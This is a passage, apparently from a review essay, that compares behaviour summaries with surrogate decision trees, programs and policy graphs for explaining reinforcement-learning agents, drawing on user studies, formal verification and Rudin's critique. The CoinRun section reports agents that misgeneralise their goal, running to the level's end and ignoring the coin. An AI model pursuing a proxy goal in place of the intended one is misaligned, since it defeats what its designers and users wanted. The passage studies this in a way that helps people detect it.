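The planned study had a second task that came closer to comparing behaviour with behaviour. Participants were to watch paired clips of the original agent and the surrogate playing the game, and rate their trust in each. The reported results contain only a rating for the tree. Comparing the two ratings could have shown whether people notice when a surrogate plays differently from the agent it is meant to explain.

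Qian and colleagues based their reading task on a protocol from *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025). That paper aims to evaluate interpretability without human participants, because user studies are expensive and researchers don't agree on a definition of interpretability. Kohler and colleagues distil expert networks into small programs, compare them, and find that no type of policy best balances interpretability and performance on every task. The comparison can help researchers choose between surrogates, but it provides no direct evidence of what a reader learns about the agent.

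### Why the results can't be compared

The studies differ in what they count as success, as the table shows.

| Study | What people had to decide | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | Which agent should play for you? | The agents' average scores |
| Huber and colleagues | What matters to this agent, and which agent is better? | Answers by the agents' trainers, and average scores |
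| Huang and colleagues (driving) | Would you take control here? | Which policy was the weaker one |
| Solomon and colleagues | Do you want to keep this update? | Average scores on 18 boards |
| Qian and colleagues | Which action does this tree give? | The tree's own output |

The correct answer depends on the agent in the summary studies, but on the tree in the ReShap study. The ReShap study therefore tests whether people can read the surrogate, not whether they know what the agent would do. A careful reader could get every question right by following the branches, even if the tree had very low fidelity.

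A reader's score on a reading test can be much higher than their accuracy in predicting the agent. Suppose a reader works out a tree's action correctly in 95 per cent of states, and so scores 95 per cent on a reading test, but the tree agrees with the agent in 78 per cent, as ReShap's tree did for one Lunar Lander agent. The reader's answer then matches the agent's action in at least 73 per cent of states, since the two kinds of error affect at most 5 + 22 = 27 per cent. It matches in at most 83 per cent, which happens if the reader's mistakes all fall where the tree is wrong and all give the agent's action.

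The summary studies have the opposite limitation, because a person who correctly picks the stronger Pac-Man player may not know which way it will turn at the next junction. The clearest exception is a 2019 experiment in which Lage and colleagues asked people to predict an agent's next action and checked their answers against what the agent did. The participants' scores can't be compared with those of people reading a tree, because the agents, the states and the number of possible actions differed, and only Lage's participants had to generalise.

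None of these experiments gave a summary to one group and a surrogate of the same agent to a comparable group, so they can't show which helps people predict an agent better or which takes less time to learn from. They also don't show that summaries are better for choosing between agents, because no participant had to choose between agents using two surrogate trees. Qian and colleagues propose testing several types of interpretable model on people, but that would only compare surrogates with each other.

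A fair comparison would give both groups the same agent and the same study time, ask them to predict its actions in new states drawn from those it visits, and score the predictions against what the agent does. Ideally, the tree group would answer some questions with the tree in view and others from memory, since an engineer at a desk can look up a branch while a passenger in a merging car has to remember it. To test how well people choose between agents, researchers would also need to check that the surrogates rank in the same order as the agents they imitate, because otherwise someone who judged the agents by their surrogates could easily pick the wrong one.

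## What do both methods miss in situations the agent rarely meets?

A behaviour summary can only show states that the agent reached during recording. Suppose a lorry ahead sheds its load on one trip in 1,000, and the car reacts badly whenever this happens. The chance of recording at least one such failure is about 5 per cent in 50 trips (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 63 per cent in 1,000. Even if no failures are recorded, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent after 50 trips and 0.3 per cent after 1,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

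An importance score can pick out a rare event only if the recordings contain it. If the lorry sheds its load once in 50 trips, HIGHLIGHTS may well select that moment, because a wrong action there would do so much harm, while a handful of random clips would almost certainly miss it. But even a recorded spill gets a low score if the agent's value estimates don't reflect the danger.

### A tree gives an answer everywhere

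Surrogates also learn from recordings, so they too miss situations that the recordings don't contain. ReShap uses only states the policy visits, which Qian and colleagues present as a strength because the data then cover the region the agent encounters. VIPER also uses states that its own trees reach, but the trees drive on the same simulated roads as the network, so VIPER has no example of a lorry shedding its load if that never happens on those roads.

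Even when a rare event is in the recordings, a small tree may fail to capture it. If the event accounts for 20 of 170,000 states, a tree that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right still has a fidelity of 99.99 per cent, so a fitting algorithm limited to a few leaves will use them for other states. VIPER's weighting gives the 20 states more influence, provided the network's value estimates reflect the danger. A summary of five clips can use one of them to show the event.

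A behaviour summary can't show what the agent does in states that were never recorded. A surrogate tree still predicts an action there, because its leaves cover every possible state. If all the recorded speeds are between 80 and 120 kilometres per hour and the tree splits at 100, it predicts the same action for a car going 10 as for one going 90. The printed tree doesn't distinguish this guess from a prediction based on thousands of examples.

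Printing the range of the training data beside each leaf would show that the car doing 10 is outside that range. This check would still miss new combinations of feature values that are each familiar, and those combinations can be the ones that matter.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its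 skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that only coincided with the reward in training.

In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same actions, so any clip from those levels fits both goals. Choosing better clips or showing more of them doesn't help. Viewers would probably conclude that the goal is to get the coin, since that is what the game is about.

A decision tree has the same difficulty. The agent sees only the screen, but suppose somebody extracts two features for the tree, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end of the level. These distances are nearly equal in training, so they separate the agent's actions equally well. The fitting algorithm must break the tie arbitrarily, for instance by taking whichever feature comes first in the data. The table shows what the two possible trees would predict.

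| Situation | Coin | End of level | Tree that split on the coin | Tree that split on the end | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | 30 steps to the right | 30 steps to the right | right | right | right |
| New level, coin already passed | 10 steps to the left | 30 steps to the right | left | right | right |

Both trees have perfect fidelity on the training levels and would keep it on any number of fresh recordings from such levels, but only one describes the agent correctly. If the designer had left out the distance to the end, assuming that only the coin matters, the algorithm could have produced only the wrong tree. VIPER's extra rounds wouldn't distinguish the two trees, because nothing the tree does in a training level can move the coin.

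The goal "run to the wall" also fits the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so its goal was apparently to keep moving right. But the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates how good each state is, gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

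The critic's error matters for summaries because this kind of agent learns state values, not Q-values, so a program would have to estimate the importance of each moment from the critic. Even if the recordings included levels with the coin in the middle, there would be no reason for the moment when the agent runs past it to get a high importance score.

This is an early result from a single game, although Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. Someone who had seen only the training mazes could not have known whether the agent would follow colour or shape.

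*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the CoinRun result, and *CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar agent. That agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. An agent that isn't pursuing the coin therefore still picks it up more than half the time, because it is on the way. One clip from a changed level could easily mislead a viewer. With five random clips, the chance that the agent gets the coin in all of them is only about 7 per cent, although some of the misses would happen because the agent died, not because it passed the coin by.

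Researchers have also found ways to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In the 2022 replication, an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, it kept relying on position until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In the 2023 paper, the agent instead went on learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards, and it learned to go back for the coin.

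All of these change the agent. Somebody who has to explain a finished agent can only change the situations in which they observe it.

### Walking the agent somewhere new

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, show viewers how an agent behaves in places it wouldn't normally go. Their method has four steps:

1. They run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random moment.
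2. A second policy takes control for a fixed number of steps and steers towards states that the agent doesn't usually visit.
3. The agent takes over again and finishes the episode.
4. Viewers watch what the agent does from that point on.

Frost and colleagues move the agent to the state step by step through the environment, which ensures that the agent could reach it. Placing the agent directly in an arbitrary state would be simpler, but many such states could never arise.

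The method was tested in a grid of four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from the top left room, and usually failed when it started from another room, the test room. The paper places the test room at the bottom right in one passage and the top right in another. Viewers saw ten clips from the training environment. One group saw random clips, another saw clips containing the states where the agent was most certain of its action, and the third saw clips from the new starting points. In the first task, viewers picked out the agent's behaviour in the test room from three videos. In the second, they predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given state.

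| Clips shown | Picked the right video (chance 33%) | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Most certain states | 15% | 64% |
| New starting points | 36% | 69% |

Clips from the new starting points did significantly better than the other clips in the first task, which had only ten people per group. The differences in the second task were not significant.

The first two groups saw no clips of the agent in the test room, and their scores in the first column are far worse than guessing. They had mostly watched an agent succeed, so they presumably chose one of the wrong videos, which showed a policy that always succeeds. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. When a summary leaves out an unfamiliar room, viewers still form expectations about how the agent will behave there,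 and here those expectations were wrong.

Seeing the agent in the test room brought people back to roughly chance. The clips seem to have removed a false belief without replacing it with a correct one. The percentages from the second task are also less encouraging than they look, because each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, a person who always predicted failure would have scored 75 per cent, more than any group did.

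Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their test was easy for the method. They wrote the exploring policy by hand, which is feasible in a small grid but not for a car, and they changed only the agent's starting position. They don't expect the method to help when the new states are unreachable from the training environment, or when the whole environment responds differently, as it would for a car on ice.

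### Generating states the agent has never seen

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate the states artificially. They record 10,000 frames of the agent acting, with one action in ten chosen at random, and train a second neural network to produce similar images from a code of 100 numbers. They then adjust the code until the image meets a chosen target, such as a very low expected return or a large gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values. The second target is a smoothed version of the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select the highest-scoring recorded states.

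They used the method on an agent that plays Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. When they generated states in which the agent strongly favoured a particular action, many showed an almost empty oxygen meter, whichever action they had chosen. Since going up is the only sensible action with so little oxygen, they suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface. Watching it play confirmed that suffocation was its main cause of death. They concede that someone could have found this flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but checking a few images took much less time.

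A driving experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues shows what happens when the agent doesn't recognise a danger. They trained an agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated images of states in which the agent predicted a low return. The images showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers concluded that the agent hadn't learned how serious such a collision was. When they tested it in a second simulator, where pedestrians walked into the road while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

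The search missed the car's worst fault because it relied on the car's own estimates. The researchers found the fault by noticing what was missing from the images, as Huang and colleagues expect viewers of critical states to do. But the paper shows 16 of these images, and many things are missing from them, so somebody had to think of pedestrians and then build a simulator in which pedestrians behave carelessly.

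It is also unclear how far to trust an artificial image. Rupprecht and colleagues tested their generator by letting agents play while seeing only its reconstructions of the real frames. In Pong, the agent's average score stayed at 14. In Q*bert it fell from 64 to 31, so that agent evidently reacted differently to the reconstructions. The generator doesn't simply copy training frames, since 73 per cent of its images differed from the nearest one in more than a fifth of their pixels. But this doesn't show that the situations in the new images could occur in the game. The images also lack a real sequence of events, so viewers can't see what the agent's action leads to.

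### Evolving the starting state

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, keep real trajectories but search for the best places to start them. They use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes small changes to a population of candidates and favours those that score well. Each candidate is a starting state, and the agent acts from there to produce a demonstration. The score combines the variety within a demonstration, how certain the agent is of its actions, and how much the demonstrations in the population differ from each other. (The "surrogate" in the title is this score, which stands in for how informative a demonstration is. It has nothing to do with surrogate models.)

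Two of the three parts of the score measure variety, so the search depends less than Rupprecht's on the agent's own estimates of danger. Altmann and colleagues assess the demonstrations by plotting the trajectories and using several measures, including one based on reward and one they call fidelity. These measures describe the demonstrations, but finding out whether viewers can use them to predict the agent's behaviour requires a test with human participants, like Frost's.

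### Would wider data help a surrogate as much?

Frost's clips and Altmann's demonstrations are records of states and actions, so researchers could add them to a surrogate's training set. Neither Frost and colleagues nor Rupprecht and colleagues tried this with their own data. A surrogate might well gain more than a viewer does, because a tree can learn from thousands of clips and Frost's viewers saw ten. In the CoinRun example, adding a few levels with the coin in a new place would distinguish the two features, because the distance to the end would then predict the agent's actions slightly better than the distance to the coin.

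The extra data may also lower a tree's fidelity in everyday driving because, as with the small trees in Frozen Lake, leaves used for one set of states are not available for another. A summary has the same trade-off, since each clip from a strange starting point replaces a clip of normal behaviour. For a tree, someone has to decide how much the unfamiliar states should count, and a single fidelity score would not show how they had decided. Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar states would be more useful.

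Artificial images are riskier for fitting a tree than for showing to a person, who can dismiss an impossible picture such as a car floating above the road. The fitting algorithm treats that picture like any other example and may use some of the tree's leaves on states that can't occur. A readable tree would also need the images to be described by named features.

More data from the wrong situations wouldn't help either method. Frost's exploring policy could move the agent anywhere in a CoinRun training level, but it couldn't move the coin away from the wall. Rupprecht's generator would have seen thousands of frames with the coin beside the wall and none with it elsewhere, so it would be unlikely to separate the two. Altmann's search could find the failure if it could change the coin's position. In each case, somebody has to suspect that the coin's position matters before a summary or a tree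 can show that it does.

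## What can a surrogate model do that a set of examples cannot?

People can use a surrogate model for calculations. They can sometimes prove that it never makes a particular mistake, work out where its action would change, estimate how likely different futures are, and correct a fault by hand. All of this applies to the surrogate, but not necessarily to the agent.

### Proving that a failure can't happen

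Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a VIPER tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom of the screen. Five numbers describe each state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position.

It is enough to consider one fall of the ball at a time. If every ball that starts falling from the upper half of the screen is rising again within 40 steps, the paddle must have hit it. The ball then bounces off the top and falls from the upper half again, so the same reasoning applies to every later fall. In symbols, the claim is

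(F ∧ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀) ⇒ (U₁ ∨ … ∨ U₄₀),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". F means that the ball starts in the upper half and is falling, φₜ means that step t follows from the previous one under the tree's action and the game's physics, and Uₜ means that the ball is rising at step t. All of these reduce to linear inequalities, so a program called Z3 can search for a starting state that makes the claim false. If there is none, the tree never loses from any of the infinitely many starting states.

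The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in test runs, but Z3 found a state from which it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two possible repairs: adding a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region, or lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine. Z3 proved that the tree never loses with either repair. A summary of the test runs couldn't have shown the tree losing, because it never lost in them.

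They checked three other properties, on a cart that balances a pole and on the Atari version of Pong.

| Property | Task | What the check established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Simplified Pong | The repaired tree never loses | under 5 seconds |
| Correctness | Cart and pole | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Stability | Cart and pole | The system settles at its goal after a small disturbance | 3.9 seconds |
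| Robustness | Atari Pong | How far the inputs can shift before the action changes, at five states | about 3 seconds per state |

Some of these results are limited. Ten steps is a twentieth of a full episode, and both cart-and-pole checks use approximations of the physics. The robustness check shows only that small changes in the input don't alter the tree's action, not that the tree plays well. But it doesn't need a model of the game's physics, which Bastani and colleagues didn't have for Atari Pong.

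For comparison, Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, measured the robustness of a network with the same seven inputs as the tree. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Finding where the action changes

Engineers often want to know how much a situation would have to change before the agent acted differently. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, built surrogates that answer this exactly. A MoËT model contains several decision trees and a linear formula that selects which one to use. For the cart and pole, the whole surrogate reduces to one rule. It pushes right if

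2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1

and left otherwise. Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, θ is the pole's angle in radians, and ω is how fast that angle is changing. If x, v and ω are all zero, the action changes at θ = −1/20.64, which is a tilt of about 2.8 degrees to one side. If ω is 0.1, it changes at about 9.8 degrees on the same side.

Examples only give a range for the tilt at which the policy changes its action. If one clip shows a push to the left at a tilt of 4 degrees and another shows a push to the right at 1 degree, the action changes somewhere in between, provided the other three quantities are the same in both clips, which they rarely would be in real recordings.

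A user who can query the agent about chosen states can narrow the range by asking about its midpoint, then the midpoint of the half that contains the change, and so on. Five questions would reduce 3 degrees to less than 0.1. This takes more work than reading a formula, and the user has to start again for each new combination of the other quantities. But the answers come from the agent, while the figure of 2.8 degrees comes from the surrogate. Vasic and colleagues report that their best cart-and-pole surrogates agreed with the agent in over 99 per cent of states. The remaining disagreements probably lie close to the point where the action changes, so the exact threshold may be one of the less reliable parts of the rule.

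A solver such as Z3 can also search for states in which two surrogates act differently. DISAGREEMENTS finds such states for two agents, but only among the states they visit, while a solver can search all states. Larger models take longer to check. Checking the safety of the pole took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds for models with two trees and up to 336 seconds for models with eight.

### Forecasting the next few actions

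A handful of clips can show several possible futures without showing how likely each one is. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, build a different kind of tree, in which each node is an action and each path from the top is a sequence the agent might follow from its current state. The method works as follows:

1. It makes many simulated copies of the current state and takes the agent's chosen action in all of them.
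2. Chance events lead the copies to different states, so it groups them by the action the agent would take next.
3. To keep the tree small, it can drop the rarer actions and move their copies to the remaining group whose action costs least by the agent's own Q-values.
4. It repeats this for each group until it reaches a set depth or the group becomes too small.

If 1,200 of 2,000 copies reach a node, the estimated probability of that sequence of actions is 60 per cent. Each node also shows the agent's expected return from there and example states that lead to it.

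One test case was an agent that decides in which order cities should start vaccinating during an epidemic. The tree showed that the agent favoured cities where many people could still catch the disease over the most heavily infected ones, which gave the vaccine time to work. When the trees chose the actions in place of the agent, their average score over 100 starting states was 1.6 per cent worse than the agent's. The score of a surrogate built with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one state, was 23.0 per cent worse than the agent's.

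Mern and colleagues didn't report how often the forecasts came true, but some errors are likely. They stopped extending any branch with fewer than 250 of the 2,000 copies, so the tree doesn't show what follows a sequence with a probability below 12.5 per cent. The copies that change groups in step 3 also take an action the agent would not have chosen, so everything after that is a forecast of the tree's behaviour rather than the agent's. The problem is worse when outcomes depend heavily on chance. In a grid where every move succeeded, the tree matched the original policy's performance, but it did 8 per cent worse when only 70 per cent of moves succeeded.

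The agent can also be made to follow the forecast. Mern and colleagues let it choose only from the actions in the tree at each step, which guarantees that it follows one of the branches but changes its behaviour.

### Editing the policy

Someone who spots a fault in an agent's behaviour from a clip usually has to retrain the agent to correct it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) turned surrogate trees into short Python programs and corrected three of the programs by hand in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*.

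According to the Seaquest manual, players should rescue divers, but the agent earns reward for killing enemies and none for saving divers. It therefore learns not to bring the divers it collects to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the start of the program that sends the submarine up whenever a diver's recorded position is above zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent.

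In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which almost always matches the height of the ball. The two heights stop matching in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and performance drops. Using the ball's height in that test instead prevented the drop and made no difference in the normal game.

Tennis was too complicated for a single program of up to 64 nodes to match the network. Kohler and colleagues fitted one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a rule that switches between them. This combination did better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes.

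The people who edited these programs had also designed the method, so others might find editing them harder. Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated the Pong program as easier to interpret than the policies from three other methods, but ratings don't show whether they could have corrected it. Edits are also limited to the features in the program. If these don't include the submarine's oxygen level, for example, nobody can add a rule to surface when oxygen runs low.

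### Does the proof apply to the agent?

None of these edits changes the network, which still leaves the divers underwater. Proofs about a surrogate don't carry over to the network either. Bastani and colleagues note that the original Pong network didn't have the fault that Z3 found in the tree, but that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. The later proof about the tree doesn't rule out other faults in the network.

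A proof about the tree would also hold for the network if both took the same action in every state the proof covers. But checking this would require the solver to analyse the network too, and Vasic and colleagues say this doesn't scale to networks of any reasonable size. High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the proof holds for the network, which could match the tree in 249 of 250 steps, a fidelity of 99.6 per cent, and still lose the game by moving the wrong way just as the ball lands.

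The stability result has even less to do with the original agent. The cart-and-pole network and its tree both kept the pole up for the full 200 steps, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore fitted another tree to a conventional controller with known stability guarantees, and proved that this tree was stable.

So a proof about the surrogate protects users only if the surrogate makes the decisions. Bastani and colleagues intended their trees to do this, but a tree that drives the car replaces the original policy instead of explaining it, and if the tree performs worse, the car drives worse. While the network drives, the surrogate's what-if answers and forecasts can still be useful as estimates, though they are sometimes wrong.

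### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

If a readable model will make the decisions, the network may be unnecessary. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are readable from the start. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of an opaque model's behaviour, so her criticism of explanations applies directly to surrogates.

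Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Strictly, then, a surrogate is either wrong somewhere or could replace the network, and both possibilities favour using a readable model. She adds that if an explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, users can't tell which tenth is wrong, so they can't trust either the explanation or the original model.

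Rudin's other main objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Suppose an opaque model uses only age and criminal history to predict whether a person released from prison will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin describes, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs quite accurately from race. Readers would then wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

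One of Kohler and colleagues' results shows how this can happen with a policy. They fitted a program to an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program matched the expert's actions 100 per cent of the time, but it tests nitrogen, grain weight and biomass as well as the number of days. Someone who read only the program could think the expert's rule depended on measurements of the crop, when it depends only on the number of days since sowing. The Pong program may mislead in a similar way. The two heights are so closely correlated that the program's use of the opponent's paddle doesn't prove that the network relies on it too.

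Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, and that interpreting the results helped her team correct the data. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

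Her evidence is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as ages and numbers of arrests, and weaker for camera images, such as those a self-driving car uses. Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. Kohler and colleagues' programs matched or beat neural networks on six of eight Atari games but couldn't control two simulated walking robots.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's critics dispute that readable models are always good enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* points out that many real problems are too complex for such models, and cites an argument that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best average results, even if it is opaque.

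Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required its models to be strictly true. Physicists deliberately leave out friction, for example, and still learn from the result, so an explanation can be useful without being exact. But physicists usually know what they have left out and when it matters, while nobody chooses where a fitted tree differs from the network. The comparison is more convincing if the tree comes with a record of those differences.

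*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) bases its case on evidence that explanations help people. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw which parts of an X-ray had influenced it. Another study found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, a kind of what-if question that a surrogate policy can answer. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations have made teams less accurate in other studies. The evidence also comes from systems that classify or predict, not from agents that act over many steps.

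Models that are readable from the start can also give misleading explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that researchers later found that several supposedly readable designs give unfaithful explanations. According to *No silver bullet*, even a branch of a decision tree can include many conditions that make no difference to the outcome. A program can quickly remove these, but a person reading the tree may take them for reasons.

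These replies are reasonable grounds for using surrogates as rough guides to an agent. But proving that a surrogate is safe doesn't prove that the agent is, because a single disagreement between them may cause a crash.

### Real actions, selected clips

Rudin's first objection doesn't apply to behaviour summaries, because their clips show what the agent did rather than the output of a model fitted to its behaviour.

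An explanation can also be faithful to what the agent relied on, which is the sense used in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026). Unlike a clip, a surrogate tree gives an account of what the agent relied on. That account can be wrong even if the tree matches every one of the agent's actions, as the fertiliser program shows.

Real clips can still mislead if somebody chooses them selectively. Suppose a car botches one merge in ten and its makers have recorded 1,000 merges. They could make the car look faultless by showing five clean merges, or useless by showing five botched ones. Even five clips chosen at random would include a botched merge only 41 per cent of the time.

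Rudin criticises a similar practice with saliency maps. Researchers often show the map only for the correct label, such as "Siberian husky" for a picture of a husky. In her example, the map for "transverse flute" looks almost the same, so the first map does little to explain why the network chose "husky". Viewers who never see the second map may trust the method and the network too much.

A published selection rule makes deliberate cherry-picking harder, but it can still produce an unrepresentative set, as when every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one car happened to show it in the rightmost lane. It is also hard to measure how misleading a summary is, because a set of real clips contains no wrong actions to count. An inspector has to compare the summary with the full recordings or test what viewers conclude from it.

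## Can one explanation combine examples with a model?

A set of recorded examples becomes a model of the policy once it has a rule for applying the examples to new states. Suppose one clip shows the car leaving the highway when the exit is 300 metres ahead, and another shows it staying on when the exit is 2,000 metres ahead. The rule "expect whatever the car did in the most similar example" gives a prediction for any distance. If similarity means the difference in metres, the prediction changes at 1,150 metres, so the two clips and the rule are equivalent to a decision tree with one split.

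The prediction depends on the rule for measuring similarity as much as on the examples. Someone who compares ratios instead of differences would put the change at about 775 metres. At 900 metres, two people who had seen the same clips but used different rules would then expect opposite actions. A behaviour summary leaves viewers to choose their own measure of similarity, whereas a surrogate made of examples includes one.

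In 2021, Soares and colleagues built a surrogate model from prototype rules, each of which pairs an example with the action to expect in states that resemble it. Saulières lists it among the surrogate models. The imitation learner that Lage and colleagues used to choose examples also predicted actions from similarity to examples, but viewers saw only the examples.

A published measure of similarity lets every reader make the same prediction and lets researchers calculate the fidelity of the whole set of prototypes. But the explanation can now be wrong, because its predictions for states between prototypes are guesses. It can also take a lot of work to use, because a reader with 50 prototypes has to compare a new state with all of them, while a balanced tree with 50 leaves takes at most six comparisons.

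### Grouping states into a graph

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build abstract policy graphs, which link groups of states that the agent treats alike, as follows:

1. They collect transitions, each of which records a state, an action and the next state. They discard any in which the current policy would have acted differently.
2. They put all the states with the same action into one group.
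3. Within each group, they measure how strongly each yes-or-no feature affects V(s), the return the agent expects from state s.
4. They find the feature with the strongest effect in any group and split that group in two by it. They repeat this until no effect exceeds a threshold ε.
5. They link the groups with arrows. Each arrow carries a probability, which is the share of transitions from one group that lead to the other.

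Each group's label is its action, and the features used in the splits describe which states belong to it. The effect of a feature in step 3 is the size of

(q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group.

Suppose the car brakes in a group of states whose average value is −10 on dry roads and −14 on icy ones. If half the roads are icy, the effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If only 1 per cent are icy, it is about 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the graph separates icy roads from dry ones only in the first case. The graph can therefore leave a rare danger inside a larger group, even if the agent assigns it a lower value.

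The graph shows how often each thing happens next, which a set of clips does not. But it can contain sequences that never happen. Suppose the car enters the group "cruise in the right lane" equally often from a slip road and after overtaking. After the slip road it always speeds up next, and after overtaking it always leaves the highway. The graph gives both continuations a probability of 50 per cent, whichever way the car came. A reader could follow the arrows from the slip road straight to the next exit, a route the car never takes, although every arrow comes from real transitions.

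Topin and Veloso acknowledge this source of error, which comes from assuming that the next group depends only on the current one. They measured it in an artificial manufacturing task, where the agent makes an item from components that may need components of their own. With 15 kinds of item, the task has 32,768 states. The graph consistently predicted the agent's later actions when outcomes were certain, but when outcomes depended on chance, its accuracy fell gradually for actions further ahead.

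The graphs also stayed small. As the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of item types. But Topin and Veloso chose a task in which many states call for the same treatment, and all its features were yes-or-no, such as whether the agent has a certain component. For a car, someone would first have to divide speeds and distances into ranges.

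*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) makes such graphs easier to read by describing the groups in ordinary language. The paper reports that people given the graph interpreted trained agents' policies accurately 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the next best method. Because people could hardly use the alternative, the result is better evidence that CAPS is readable than that it would beat a good set of clips.

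CAPS stands for "Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries", and *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) also presents it as a way to summarise a policy. But Saulières lists it, like other policy graphs, as a surrogate model. His label seems better, because such a graph assigns an action to every state that fits a group's description, including states that nobody recorded, and can be wrong about them.

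### Running the graph as an agent

Researchers can test a policy graph by using it to choose actions. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domenech i Vila and colleagues (2024) describe each state with predicates, short statements such as "the pole is falling to the left". They record how often the agent takes each action in each described state, then build a surrogate agent that chooses actions with the same frequencies.

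If the surrogate reaches a state that isn't in the graph, it looks for one in the graph that differs in at most one predicate and acts as it would there. If there is none, it acts at random. A reader can therefore tell when the graph has no evidence about a state, which a decision tree doesn't show. The one-predicate rule is riskier, since a single predicate may determine which action is right. For example, a cook who treats a soup that is still cooking as finished will serve it too early.

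On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the original agent succeeded in 78.65 per cent of episodes and the graph in 78.16 per cent. As with decision trees, though, nearly equal performance was weak evidence of similar behaviour. The correlation between the two agents' average cart movements was only 0.26, and between their pole movements it was 0.55. The graph also failed unusually often between steps 25 and 50, probably because the predicates were too coarse for difficult positions.

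Domenech i Vila and colleagues then applied the method to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. Their ten predicates allow 37,324,800 states, so even 1,500 recorded episodes per kitchen covered only a small part of them. They compared a *stochastic* version of each graph, which keeps the probabilities of all the agent's actions, with a *greedy* version, which keeps only the most likely action in each state.

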